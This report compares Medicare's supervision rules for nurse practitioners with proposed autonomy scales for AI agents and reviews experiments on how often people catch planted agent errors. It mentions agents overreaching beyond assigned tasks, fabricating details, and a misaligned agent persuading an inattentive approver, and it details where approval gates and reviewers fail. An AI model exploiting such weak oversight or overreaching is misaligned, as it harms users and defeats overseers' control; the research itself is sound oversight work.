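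In *Frequency Of Indirect Billing To Medicare For Nurse Practitioner And Physician Assistant Office Visits*, Patel, Huskamp and colleagues (2022) found a more direct clue in prescriptions, which carry the prescriber's number. If a patient fills a nurse practitioner's prescription within a day of an office visit, but the visit's claim carries a physician's number, the nurse practitioner probably saw the patient.

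This method works only for visits that lead to a prescription, so the researchers had to assume that other visits follow the same pattern. It can also misclassify individual visits. A nurse practitioner might write a prescription for a patient whom the physician examined, and the method would then count a genuine physician visit as hidden. It would miss a hidden visit if the physician wrote the prescription for a patient whom the nurse practitioner examined, which is especially likely in states that limit what nurse practitioners may prescribe.

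*Quantifying Indirect Billing Within the Medicare Physician Fee Schedule* (Mulcahy, Patel and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to more kinds of service, to clinical nurse specialists, and to Medicare Advantage, the private plans many Medicare patients choose. The researchers could link about a quarter of visits to a prescription and used a statistical model to estimate the rest.

| Estimate | Year | Share of visits billed under a physician |
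|---|---|---|
| MedPAC, nurse practitioners | 2016 | Over 40% |
| MedPAC, physician assistants | 2016 | About 30% |
| Patel and colleagues, both professions | 2010 | 54.3% |
| Patel and colleagues, both professions | 2018 | 37.8% |
| Mulcahy and colleagues, including Medicare Advantage | 2016 | 45.1% |
| Mulcahy and colleagues, including Medicare Advantage | 2022 | 38.9% |

The estimates agree reasonably well on the overall share of hidden visits (around 40%, give or take ten points), but they differ on the details. MedPAC found more hidden visits among nurse practitioners than physician assistants, while Patel and colleagues found the opposite for 2018, with 35.6% for nurse practitioners and 42.0% for physician assistants. They also cite a study of electronic health records that put the share at 51% for nurse practitioners' primary care visits in 2017.

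The abstract of Patel's paper gives 10.9 million indirectly billed visits in 2010 and 30.6 million in 2018, but the results section gives almost the same totals for all visits by the two professions, whether billed directly or indirectly. Applying the paper's percentages to those totals gives about 5.9 million indirectly billed visits in 2010 and 11.6 million in 2018. For 2022, Mulcahy and colleagues estimated 37.6 million, but that figure includes Medicare Advantage and more types of service, so the two counts don't show that these visits tripled in four years.

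Paying 85% for these visits would have saved traditional Medicare alone an estimated $194 million in 2018, according to Patel's study, and $270 million in 2022, according to Mulcahy's. *The cost of indirect billing for traditional Medicare beneficiaries* (Neprash and Mulcahy, 2025) estimates that indirect billing also cost patients an extra $102.4 million in 2023. That figure is probably somewhat high, because it includes deductibles that many patients would have used up on other care, and supplementary insurance often covers the patient's share.

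Revenue only partly explains how practices bill. In 2018, they billed about 62% of established patients' visits with nurse practitioners and physician assistants directly, at the lower rate. Some of those visits didn't qualify for the higher rate because they were for new problems, and others may have had no physician available to supervise. Patel and colleagues suggest that practices weigh the extra revenue against the work of meeting the conditions. Incident-to billing was also more common where state law restricts nurse practitioners most. Its share was about 11 percentage points lower in counties where they can practice independently. This pattern is consistent with a payment motive, because a practice that must have a physician on hand anyway gives up little by claiming the higher rate.

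About 70% of practices billed more than four-fifths of these visits under a physician, and most of the rest billed more than four-fifths directly. This looks more like an office policy than a decision made at each visit based on who was in the building. However, many of these practices were small, and a practice with only a few visits in the data can easily land at one extreme by chance.

### What hidden visits do to research

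Hidden visits can distort any study that uses claims to compare physicians with nurse practitioners. Suppose nurse practitioners handle 2,500 of 10,000 visits and physicians handle the other 7,500. Nurse practitioners make an error in 3% of visits and physicians in 2%, so the true gap is 1.0 percentage point. (These rates are invented. In a literature review, O'Donnell and Bloniarz found that the two groups appear to provide care of comparable quality.) Practices bill 40% of the nurse practitioners' visits, or 1,000, under physicians' numbers.

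The claims now list 8,500 visits under physicians' numbers. Physicians made 150 errors in these visits and nurse practitioners made 30, for an error rate of 180 / 8,500, or 2.12%. The 1,500 visits still under nurse practitioners' numbers have 45 errors, or 3%, so the measured gap is about 0.88 percentage points.

As long as the hidden visits are typical of nurse practitioners' work, the general formula is

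measured gap = true gap × (1 − h)

where h is the share of physician-billed visits that someone else carried out. In the example, h is 1,000 / 8,500, or about 12%. O'Donnell and Bloniarz estimated the real figure at about 5% of office visits in 2016. Mulcahy and colleagues put it at 9% for that year and 14% for 2022. It rose even as the hidden share of nurse practitioners' and physician assistants' own visits fell, because the two professions were doing so many more visits. For the median surgical specialist, it was about 30%, so a quality score based on that physician's claims would partly measure other people's work.

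A gap that shrinks by about a tenth is a minor problem, but the distortion is much larger if the hidden visits are unusually easy or hard. The next table keeps nurse practitioners' overall error rate at 3% and changes only the rate in their hidden visits.

| Error rate in hidden visits | Measured rate, nurse practitioners | Measured rate, physicians | Measured gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.67% | 2.00% | 1.67 |
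| 3% | 3.00% | 2.12% | 0.88 |
| 4% | 2.33% | 2.24% | 0.10 |
| 5% | 1.67% | 2.35% | −0.69 |

The measured gap grows by two-thirds if the hidden visits are somewhat easier than average, and almost vanishes if they are somewhat harder. In the last row, nurse practitioners appear safer than physicians. A larger sample would not correct this error, because it comes from the labels.

It's hard to say which row is closest to reality. The billing rules exclude new patients and new problems, so the hidden visits should be easier ones. But Neprash and Mulcahy found that patients with four or more chronic conditions were 19 percentage points more likely than those with none to have at least one hidden visit. Part of that gap must be because sicker patients have more visits of every kind.

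In traditional Medicare in 2022, hidden visits made up 35.7% of the total and 40.6% of the spending. The difference between the 100% and 85% payment rates alone would make their spending share about 39.5%. This suggests that practices billed hidden visits as about as complex as the others, though two visits with the same price can carry very different risks.

The same gap in the records makes it harder to study supervision itself. The natural test of direct supervision in office care would compare nurse practitioners' incident-to visits, which require it, with the visits they bill under their own names, which often don't. But in the claims, incident-to visits are mixed in with physicians' own work.

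Researchers could use prescriptions to separate the two groups, but most practices bill nearly all their visits one way, so the comparison would largely be between different practices. It would be better to compare visits within practices that use both methods, which accounted for roughly a quarter of the visits Patel and colleagues observed. Even then, researchers would know that a practice had claimed direct supervision but not whether anyone had provided it.

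### Whether to end the practice or mark it

In January 2019, MedPAC recommended that Congress end incident-to billing for nurse practitioners, physician assistants and similar clinicians and require them to bill under their own numbers. It described the practice as a leftover from a time when these clinicians couldn't bill Medicare directly. Ending it would save money and show who was treating patients. MedPAC argued that the change would affect billing but not state supervision rules or how practices deliver care.

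That last claim may be too strong. A practice has less reason to keep a physician available if doing so no longer earns it the full rate. Patel and colleagues thought the change might encourage more independent practice where state law allows it, and they saw this partly as a gain in efficiency. The billing data can't show whether patients would be any less safe.

The arguments for keeping incident-to billing are mainly financial. The payment was meant to cover the physician's cost of supervising. In states that still require supervision, physicians could argue that ending it would leave them supervising without being paid for it. Small primary care practices would also lose more than others, though the average loss for practices that bill mostly this way would be modest, at about $2,900 a year. The American Medical Association formally opposes ending incident-to billing, according to *Nonphysician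 Clinicians*, Healthcare Economist's 2025 summary of an article by Neprash, Perkins and Mehrotra that favors ending it.

These arguments are about how much Medicare should pay, and none justifies leaving supervision off the claim. Congress could keep the 100% rate and still require a marker on the claim. In a May 2026 statement to a House subcommittee, the American Nurses Association (ANA, 2026) supported ending incident-to billing but asked Congress to at least explore ways to show who performs the services.

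Congress had not acted on MedPAC's advice by August 2026, when the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget (CRFB, 2026) again urged lawmakers to consider it. In its letter, CRFB repeated MedPAC's old estimate that Medicare would save between $1 billion and $5 billion over five years. Mulcahy's figure of $270 million a year would put the savings near the bottom of that range. CRFB also cited a November 2024 entry on incident-to payments in the Inspector General's work plan.

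When CMS announced its final 2027 fee schedule in November 2026, it promised to end duplicate billing and close loopholes but mentioned no change to incident-to visits. The agency is willing to add modifiers to claims for other purposes. Littrell reported that office-visit claims will carry new ones from January 1.

CMS has begun to separate the physician's work from the staff's in advance care planning. The two new codes for 2027 cover conversations that staff hold, and CMS's *Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Proposed Rule* (2026) would have reserved the existing codes for time the billing practitioner spends personally. CMS called a similar distinction operationally difficult in 2009. Separating the work this way should let researchers count how often staff hold these conversations, but claims still won't show whether the supervisor was available.

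## How supervision levels for AI agents are written today

Medicare wrote its supervision tiers as conditions of payment, but the supervision levels for AI agents come mostly from researchers and companies, and none of the scales below has the force of law. Engineers used similar scales earlier. Sheridan and Verplank drew up a ten-level scale of automation for remotely operated undersea equipment in 1978, and the car industry later adopted levels for self-driving (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026, *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*). Most of the new scales have five levels, but they differ in what a level measures.

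### Five roles for the user

Much of the later work starts from the scale in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025). The paper defines autonomy as how far developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and it names each level after the user's role.

| Level and role | How the work is divided | Required controls |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user plans and directs, and the agent helps on request | The user manages the planning; the agent acts only when invoked or approved |
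| 2. Collaborator | Both plan and carry out tasks, often in parallel | Either can hand control to the other; both can see progress |
| 3. Consultant | The agent does most of the work but asks for the user's expertise and preferences | Ways for the user to give detailed feedback, beyond yes or no |
| 4. Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential | Approval requests for consequential actions, under conditions the user can adjust |
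| 5. Observer | The agent makes every decision, and the user can read its activity logs | An emergency off switch |

Suppose a user asks for a report on how generative AI has affected the US economy. A level 3 agent might ask what the user wants from the report. A level 4 agent picks a format itself, such as a bulleted summary, and asks only for confirmation. A level 5 agent delivers the finished report without asking anything.

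According to Feng and colleagues, developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from its ability. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a simple agent that runs calculations in the background all day with nobody watching has high autonomy.

Level 4 relies on approval gates, but the paper leaves open how to keep users engaged enough to avoid "meaningless rubber stamping". It also leaves open how to stop a misaligned agent, one whose aims conflict with its user's, from gradually persuading an inattentive user to approve risky actions, and how an agent can reliably tell which actions are consequential. These gaps are serious because an approver at this level may look only at what the agent brings to them. If the user approves everything without reading, level 4 is hardly different from level 5.

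The definition of "user" covers any entity, human or AI, that makes the initial request. The approver of a level 4 agent could therefore be another agent, so the level alone doesn't establish that a person is involved.

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. The developer would submit a working agent and evidence that it behaves at that level and no higher. The developer would have to renew the certificate if the agent's model, tools or environment changed.

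They also sketch a test for assigning levels. Testers would first run the agent on a set of tasks without human help, and an agent that reached the pass mark would be level 5. If it fell short, they would add human approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration until it passed. The least human involvement it needed to pass would determine its level.

Nobody has reported running this test. The scale is supposed to describe how much an agent's design involves the user, but the test largely measures how much help the agent needs. An agent that acts without asking and often gets things wrong might need so much help to pass that testers would place it at level 2. The pass mark is also based on whether the agent completes its tasks, so the result wouldn't show whether the user's involvement prevented harm.

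### What an agent can do and what it may do

In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe a scheme they wrote for risk reviews at ExxonMobil, where they work. They argue that existing scales often confuse an agent's ability with its authority. Companies routinely separate the two for employees, who may be able to do something but still need permission.

The scheme has two five-level scales, one for capability and one for permission. Capability runs from C1, a tool that returns a result when called, to C5, a system that can run an entire operation. Permission runs from A1 to A5, nicknamed "hands on", "instructions on", "eyes on", "mind on" and "mind off". At A2 the agent only gives advice, at A3 it acts under supervision, and at A4 people set its goals and limits but no longer supervise the steps.

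The capability level caps the permission level, so a C3 agent can get at most A3. Reviewers then decide whether the risk is acceptable, based on the potential impact and whether anyone can reverse the agent's actions. If the risk is too high, they choose a lower permission level. In the rare cases where even A1 is too risky, the company should redesign the system before using it.

The paper describes two deployed systems. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling sensor data. Reviewers rated it C4 but allowed it only A3, because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other data. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 oil field reports a year. It is capable of C3 but limited to A2, because engineers can't undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down the well.

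Both decisions seem sensible, but A3 covers very different jobs for a supervisor. An agent at that level may need approval for an action, or it may act alone if someone can reverse the action or limit the damage. The paper justifies A3 for the data system partly on the grounds that repairs are reversible, but it also warns that repairs could introduce "silent" errors, which nobody can reverse until they notice them.

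The two deployments show that reviewers could apply the scale, which is useful but much less than Zheng and colleagues claim. They write that the deployments demonstrate the framework's effectiveness in managing risk, but they report no error rates, incidents or comparison with another arrangement. They leave for future work whether different reviewers would give the same system the same level.

### Reach and reversibility

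Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, adapt Feng's five levels and add a separate scale for what the agent can see and change, which they call agency:

1. The agent works only with the text it receives.
2. It can use safe local tools, such as a program that checks a form for missing fields.
3. It can read outside sources but can't change them.
4. It can make changes that are cheap to undo, such as saving a draft.
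5. It can make changes that are costly to undo, such as payments or final submissions.

On this scale, reversibility depends on the action, not on who authorized it. A payment is just as hard to recover whether or not a manager approved it first.

Safin and Balta argue that designers should set the two scales together, giving an agent less reach when humans correct it less. A program that scans new legislation day and night can run nearly unsupervised if it can only read, whereas an agent that files contracts without anyone's approval faces much higher technical and legal barriers. They draw this trade-off as a set of curves but say the curves are a sketch, not based on measurements.

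Designers can require human approval at a fixed step or have the agent ask for help when it is unsure. They can also restrict what a tool accepts or have the agent save its changes as a draft until someone commits them.

One of the paper's examples is an agent that sorts a public body's incoming documents and emails each one to the right department. In the original design, an expert had to approve every email. The designers removed this step from the final version once they expected misdirected items to be rare enough, and an expert now reviews only items that the classifier labels with low confidence. Here the system's expected performance did change the level of supervision, but the paper gives neither the error rate nor the threshold.

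The line between levels 4 and 5 of agency is probably the most important on the scale, but the paper applies it inconsistently in its examples. The paper rates sending an email as reversible because the recipient can catch a mistake. That is true of a misdirected invoice, but not of an email that discloses someone's medical details to the wrong person. In another example, an agent writes the rules that decide who is eligible for public funding, without a person approving each rule. The paper places this at level 4, the reversible level, but later refers to "irreversible rule generation".

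### When an operator does not count as oversight

A reviewer who lacks the time or skill to judge an agent's work could still satisfy any of the scales above. But Ghanem (2026) argues in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that an operator who can't meet certain conditions "is not oversight and should not be counted as such". The argument concerns software security, where AI models increasingly write code, defend it and search it for weaknesses.

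The conditions come with ways to check them. Reviewers must be able to do the task without the machine, which an organization can test by planting faults and counting how many the reviewers catch. They need enough time, and they must see the evidence and how uncertain the machine's recommendation is. They should record their own judgment before seeing that recommendation. Someone must also have a tested way to stop the system before it does damage.

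An operator who never overrides a machine that is known to make mistakes isn't really reviewing it, even if the procedure requires review. This scale comes closest of those here to separating the supervision that is required from the supervision that actually takes place.

Ghanem defines five levels, numbered 0 to 4: manual work, advice, approval of each action, freedom within preset limits, and full autonomy. The levels apply to individual actions, so one agent can be at several levels at once. For example, an agent might rank security alerts with full autonomy and block a suspicious connection within preset limits, but need approval to change the code that controls logins.

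Five criteria determine the highest permitted level:

- how much harm a mistake could do
- whether someone can undo it
- how urgent the decision is
- whether an independent check exists
- whether an attacker could influence the agent's inputs

Each organization sets its own cutoffs for "high" and "low". The urgency criterion also needs correcting. The article defines it as the time available relative to the time a reviewer needs, so a high value means plenty of time, but the rule for assigning levels treats a high value as too little time.

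The article also proposes a way to measure whether a reviewer, human or machine, is independent of the system under review. A second check is less useful if it tends to miss the same flaws that the first system produces. Ghanem compares the flaws that get through with the number expected if the two made their mistakes independently:

ρ = share of all outputs that are flawed and get past the reviewer / (share of outputs that are flawed × reviewer's miss rate on planted flaws)

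Suppose 10% of a model's programs contain a flaw, and a reviewer misses 20% of planted flaws. If their mistakes were independent, 10% × 20% = 2% of all programs would be flawed and pass review. If the actual figure is 4%, ρ is 2, and the reviewer misses the model's own flaws twice as often as planted ones. Using a different vendor's model as the reviewer may not solve this, because vendors train their models on much of the same public code.

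Ghanem expects ρ to be higher when human reviewers see the machine's verdict before forming their own. This is one of four hypotheses in the article, which says what would refute each one. The article gives a clear plan for gathering evidence, but it reports no new experiment and does not test the levels themselves.

### Turning a level into controls

Liu and colleagues, who work with the Responsible AI Institute, use Feng's levels as one input to a risk rating. An assessor also scores the agent from 1 to 3 on twelve features, including its reach, its access to sensitive data and whether its actions are reversible. The rating places the agent in one of three risk tiers, each with its own controls. Low-risk agents need basics such as audit logs, medium-risk agents might also need a kill switch, and high-risk agents might need outside validation.

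Any feature scored 3 makes the agent high-risk, as does level 5 autonomy. This is a good rule because an average could hide a serious danger. The rules for the lower tiers are less careful. Liu and colleagues include the average score to help separate low risk from medium, but it can never affect the result, because a single 2 already makes the agent at least medium-risk and an agent with only 1s always averages 1, which is low-risk. The paper illustrates the scheme with an example but offers no evidence that agents in the higher tiers cause more harm.

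A level assigned before deployment can also go out of date. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes adjusting an agent's authority whenever the evidence supporting it changes. For example, if a trading agent passed its evaluation in calm markets and the market becomes volatile, that evidence no longer applies, even though the agent is the same. The system might then lower the agent's trading limit, require human approval, or restrict it to making recommendations. New evidence could restore the agent's authority, up to a ceiling set by the person or organization that authorized it.

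The proposal also covers actions already under way. Each change in authority gets a new version number. Suppose an order is queued under version 41 when the limit falls and version 42 takes effect. The system rejects the order at the last step, and the agent needs fresh authorization to proceed.

Shajari tested the software in simulated trading scenarios, including this kind of outdated order. The tests check that the mechanism behaves as designed in one domain. They don't show that it prevents harm, and Shajari doesn't claim they do.

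The proposal also raises a problem for any single scale of supervision levels. Suppose one agent may spend up to $1,000 without approval, and another may spend up to $50,000 but needs approval each time. Neither is more restricted in every respect, so ranking them on a single scale requires deciding which restriction matters more. Shajari's system avoids this by keeping each limit separate, but this makes it much harder to summarize for a manager or a customer.

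### What official texts require

The most important binding text is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. It covers an agent only if the agent is used for a purpose that counts as high-risk, such as screening job applicants. The version in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires oversight to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The article doesn't define levels of autonomy or specify how much oversight each would need.

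Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it safely, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Agent Liability EU, a compliance website, points to a separate duty in Article 26(2), which requires the organization using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

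Article 14 is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as recognizing a face in a crowd. Before an organization acts on a match, at least two competent people must verify it separately. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for police, migration, border control and asylum systems if they consider it disproportionate.

None of this applies to high-risk systems yet. The law firm Cooley reports that amendments extending the deadlines took effect on July 27, 2026. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the rules for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III will apply from December 2, 2027. The rules for AI built into regulated products, such as machinery, will apply from August 2, 2028.

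One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. Companies that follow the EU's official standards are presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the Act. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. The rest could eventually make "commensurate" more concrete.

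On January 22, 2026, Singapore published a framework of non-binding guidance specifically for agents. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the digital ministry's announcement, recommends limiting an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data, and defining significant points at which a person must approve its actions. IMDA, the agency that developed the framework, gives high-stakes and irreversible actions as examples. It also tells organizations to audit regularly whether human oversight remains effective, which Article 14 does not explicitly require.

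US banking regulators have guidance on managing model risk, but Liu and colleagues report that it explicitly excludes generative and agentic AI. Utah's prescription pilot sets conditions for supervising AI, but only for one use.

### The scales side by side

The same level number can mean very different things in different scales. At level 4, Feng's agent needs approval for consequential actions, while Zheng's works toward a goal with nobody supervising the steps, and Ghanem's may act without anyone ever being told. Safin and Balta adapt Feng's levels but let the observer at level 5 intervene, whereas Feng's observer can only switch the agent off. In medicine, Medicare and the residency accreditor similarly define "direct" supervision differently.

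The table compares what each text specifies. Medicare's column covers general, direct and personal supervision of diagnostic tests, not the separate scheme for anesthesia.

| | Medicare's three tiers | Feng and colleagues | Zheng and colleagues | Safin and Balta | Ghanem | EU Article 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who supervises, with what competence | A physician | The user, human or AI; no competence set | A person; no competence set | A person; no competence set | Three separate human roles; operators' skill tested with planted faults | People; competence and training required by Article 26(2) |
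| Supervisor load | No limit | No limit | No limit | No limit | No limit, but tracks the review queue | No limit |
| Time to intervene | Direct: immediately available | Not set | Not set | Not set | Longer than a competent reviewer needs | Not set, but needs a way to stop the system |
| Actions that need approval | None; each tier covers a whole service | Level 1: all; level 4: consequential ones | A3: those without a way to reverse or limit harm | Level 4: consequential ones | Harmful or hard-to-undo ones, if time allows | Acting on certain biometric matches |
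| What is recorded | Not in the definitions | Activity logs at level 5 | Not set; one deployment keeps an audit trail | Audit trail, contents not set | Evidence shown, reviewer's prior judgment, overrides | Not in this article; the Act requires logs elsewhere |
| How a level is earned or lost | CMS assigns a tier to each service | Proposed certificate, renewed after changes | Risk review, within a cap set by capability | Designer's decision | Owner's decision, based on measurements repeated after model changes | No levels |
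| Tested against outcomes | Not directly | No | No | No | No | No levels to test |

None of the agent scales limits how much work one supervisor takes on. A person who approves the actions of fifty agents can be working at the same level as a person who approves the actions of one. Medicare's three tiers have no limit either, although its anesthesia scheme does. Ghanem does track whether work is piling up, which could reveal an overloaded reviewer.

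The reasons for using levels are mostly practical. Feng and colleagues want developers to choose an agent's autonomy deliberately and be able to tell others what they chose. Zheng and colleagues want lawyers, engineers and risk staff to reach consistent decisions, so they kept the number of levels small. They found five workable but accept that other organizations may prefer a different number. Safin and Balta see levels as a shared vocabulary for designing systems that comply with regulations. Ghanem thinks many arguments about "human oversight" come from confusing approving each action with supervising an agent that acts within set limits, and that separate levels make clear which one people mean.

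These are good reasons to name different arrangements, and they hold without evidence about safety. But Zheng and colleagues also expect their levels to help companies deploy agents more safely, and Ghanem argues that some actions are safe to automate only at certain levels. Those two claims need evidence, and so far they rest on reasoning and examples.

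## What people do when they supervise AI

The scales for AI agents rely on people to notice when something is wrong with an action they have to approve. In several recent experiments, researchers tested whether people do this by planting errors. People missed many of the errors, often while feeling confident.

### Catching planted errors

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each made 12 decisions to approve or deny an agent's requests, half of which were unsafe. In one scenario, the user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals, but the agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and asks permission to send it to the auditor. The request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know what is in the file.

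Volunteers who saw an ordinary prompt, with a short description of the action, approved 55% of the unsafe requests. A group that also saw the exact details, the user's original instructions and a full log of earlier steps approved 32.5%. Another group saw the same facts arranged to show how the earlier steps led to the request, and approved 24.2%. The difference between the last two groups could be chance, but the extra information clearly helped. However, volunteers using the last group's display took a median of 33 seconds per decision and refused 14% of the harmless requests, compared with 16 seconds and 8% with the ordinary prompt.

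Errors in an agent's finished work can be even harder to spot. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed Python tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the automatic checks didn't catch, and the instructions warned that those checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they didn't fix the defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

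Programming skill seemed to help. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners fixed 17%, but there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people from outside the software industry as they supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions. In a second group, an AI model approved eight routine actions and sent the other ten, including all seven that overreached, to the person for approval. That group blocked 53.9%, so seeing fewer requests, with a larger share of them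 overreaching, did not make people noticeably better at refusing them.

A third group wrote its own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. It blocked only about 40% of overreaching actions. Participants chose "ask" for 81% of their rules, which postponed most decisions, and then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Yan added people to this group after random assignment had ended, so the comparison with the other groups is not fully randomized.

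Some of the actions counted as errors are matters of taste. Of the people who approved every action individually, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which many real travelers would welcome. Excluding that action, this group blocked about 68% of the errors.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, on checking the work of an agent that browses the web. In six runs of the first study, the agent guessed a ticket price that it couldn't find, and only three participants noticed. The second study compared ways of summarizing the agent's work. People recognized 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions, but the tasks were different for each display.

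| Study | What people reviewed | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | Unsafe requests from an agent | 45% |
| Hossain and colleagues, best display | The same | 76% |
| Yan, approval of every action | Actions beyond the assigned task | 60% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Hidden defects in code | 39% |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, second study | Wrong answers from a web agent | 39% to 65%, depending on the display |

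The errors differed too much to rank the methods by these figures. The participants also had little at stake, and people might check more carefully when a mistake would have consequences for them. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes this field for relying on mostly artificial checking tasks.

*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) tracked errors in three real experiments that a person ran with a lead agent and several specialist agents. The person caught 12%, 12% and 26% of the specialist agents' known errors. The person's share of all errors, including those nobody found, must be lower. But a low share isn't necessarily a failure, because the agents may have fixed many errors before the person could see them. The agents also caught some of the person's mistakes, including a wrong data folder.

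None of these experiments randomly varied how much time people had or how many agents they watched, so none is comparable to the anesthesia research on how many rooms one person covers. Dissanayake's participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't. Haste might have caused the misses, but fixing a defect also takes time. In interviews before the experiment, several people said they checked less when they were in a hurry.

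### When wrong advice looks well supported

Explanations can make a wrong answer more convincing, even though they should make errors easier to find. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians in dermatology answer questions alone, then again after seeing an AI system's answer and its sources. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. With the AI's help, they corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

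When physicians had the right answer and the AI had the wrong one, they usually gave up their own answer if they thought a cited source supported the AI. They kept it in 8 of 23 such cases, compared with 23 of 25 cases in which they thought none of the sources supported the AI. These numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign the citations at random. Physicians whom the AI had already persuaded might also have read its sources more generously.

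The randomized trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* compared physicians who received error-free AI recommendations with others who received some erroneous ones. All of them had training in AI and were free to ignore the recommendations, but those who received the errors made less accurate diagnoses.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older mammography experiment that gives a sense of how large the effect can be. Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten were all correct, which built trust, and then 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. The experiment compared wrong suggestions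 with correct ones, not with working alone, so the gap probably overstates how much accuracy the radiologists lost by having the AI. The 30% error rate in the last 40 suggestions is also higher than most hospitals would accept.

Similarly, people in Grunde-McLaughlin's studies who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. In the third study, a new display helped people find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before.

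### A physician between the AI and the patient

Google tested a form of review that resembles how physicians oversee nurse practitioners. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes guardrailed AMIE, or g-AMIE, a version of the company's diagnostic system AMIE that interviews patients by text but may not give individual medical advice. After the interview, g-AMIE writes a clinical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A physician later reviews and edits both, then either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

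The researchers compared g-AMIE with two groups of clinicians working under the same restrictions. One group was 20 early-career primary care physicians, and the other was 10 nurse practitioners and 10 physician assistants. Actors played patients in 60 scenarios, repeating each one for g-AMIE and both groups. Twenty experienced physicians reviewed the results without knowing who had done each interview, and a separate panel of physicians rated the quality.

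| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual medical advice | 90% | 92% | 72% |
| Leading diagnosis correct (automated rating) | 82% | 63% | 53% |
| Reviewing physician approved the message, with or without edits | 93% | 93% | 80% |
| Scenarios in which edits improved the diagnosis | 7% | 17% | 20% |

The AI did well, but it's much less clear that the physicians reviewed its work well. Their edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in about 4 of the 60 scenarios and made them worse in 13. In 43% of cases, independent raters thought the reviewing physician had not edited the patient message appropriately. However, the reviewers consistently corrected details that g-AMIE had made up, and their edits tended to improve its follow-up recommendations.

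One reason is that a good first draft leaves a reviewer little to fix and a lot to spoil. Review raises accuracy only if

share wrong × share of wrong answers fixed > share right × share of right answers spoiled

Suppose the AI is right 82% of the time and the reviewer fixes half its errors. The reviewer raises accuracy as long as they change fewer than 11% of its right answers to wrong ones. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the limit drops to 2.6%. Some errors are far worse than others, so a reviewer who lowers average accuracy could still be worth having if they catch the occasional dangerous mistake, though sixty scenarios are too few to measure that.

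The simulation also limits the findings. The patients were actors following scripts, whereas a sick person may forget to mention a symptom, and no one's health depended on the result. The clinicians consulted only by text and had no training in this unfamiliar way of working, which Vedadi and colleagues say probably made them look less capable than they are. All but one of the authors worked for Google, whose parent company paid for the study. Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation took in an earlier study, but a clinic would want to see that saving with real patients.

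A randomized trial with cardiologists was more encouraging about review. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of AMIE's responses. According to the paper, they usually identified fabrications when they oversaw the system, and their assessments had fewer errors overall with its help. Because the cardiologists reported the fabrications themselves, the 6.5% excludes any they missed.

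### What approval logs can show

Experiments last minutes or hours, whereas logs can cover months of ordinary use. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, analyzed millions of interactions with its agents in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Many came from Claude Code, a coding agent that asks permission for each action unless the user changes the settings.

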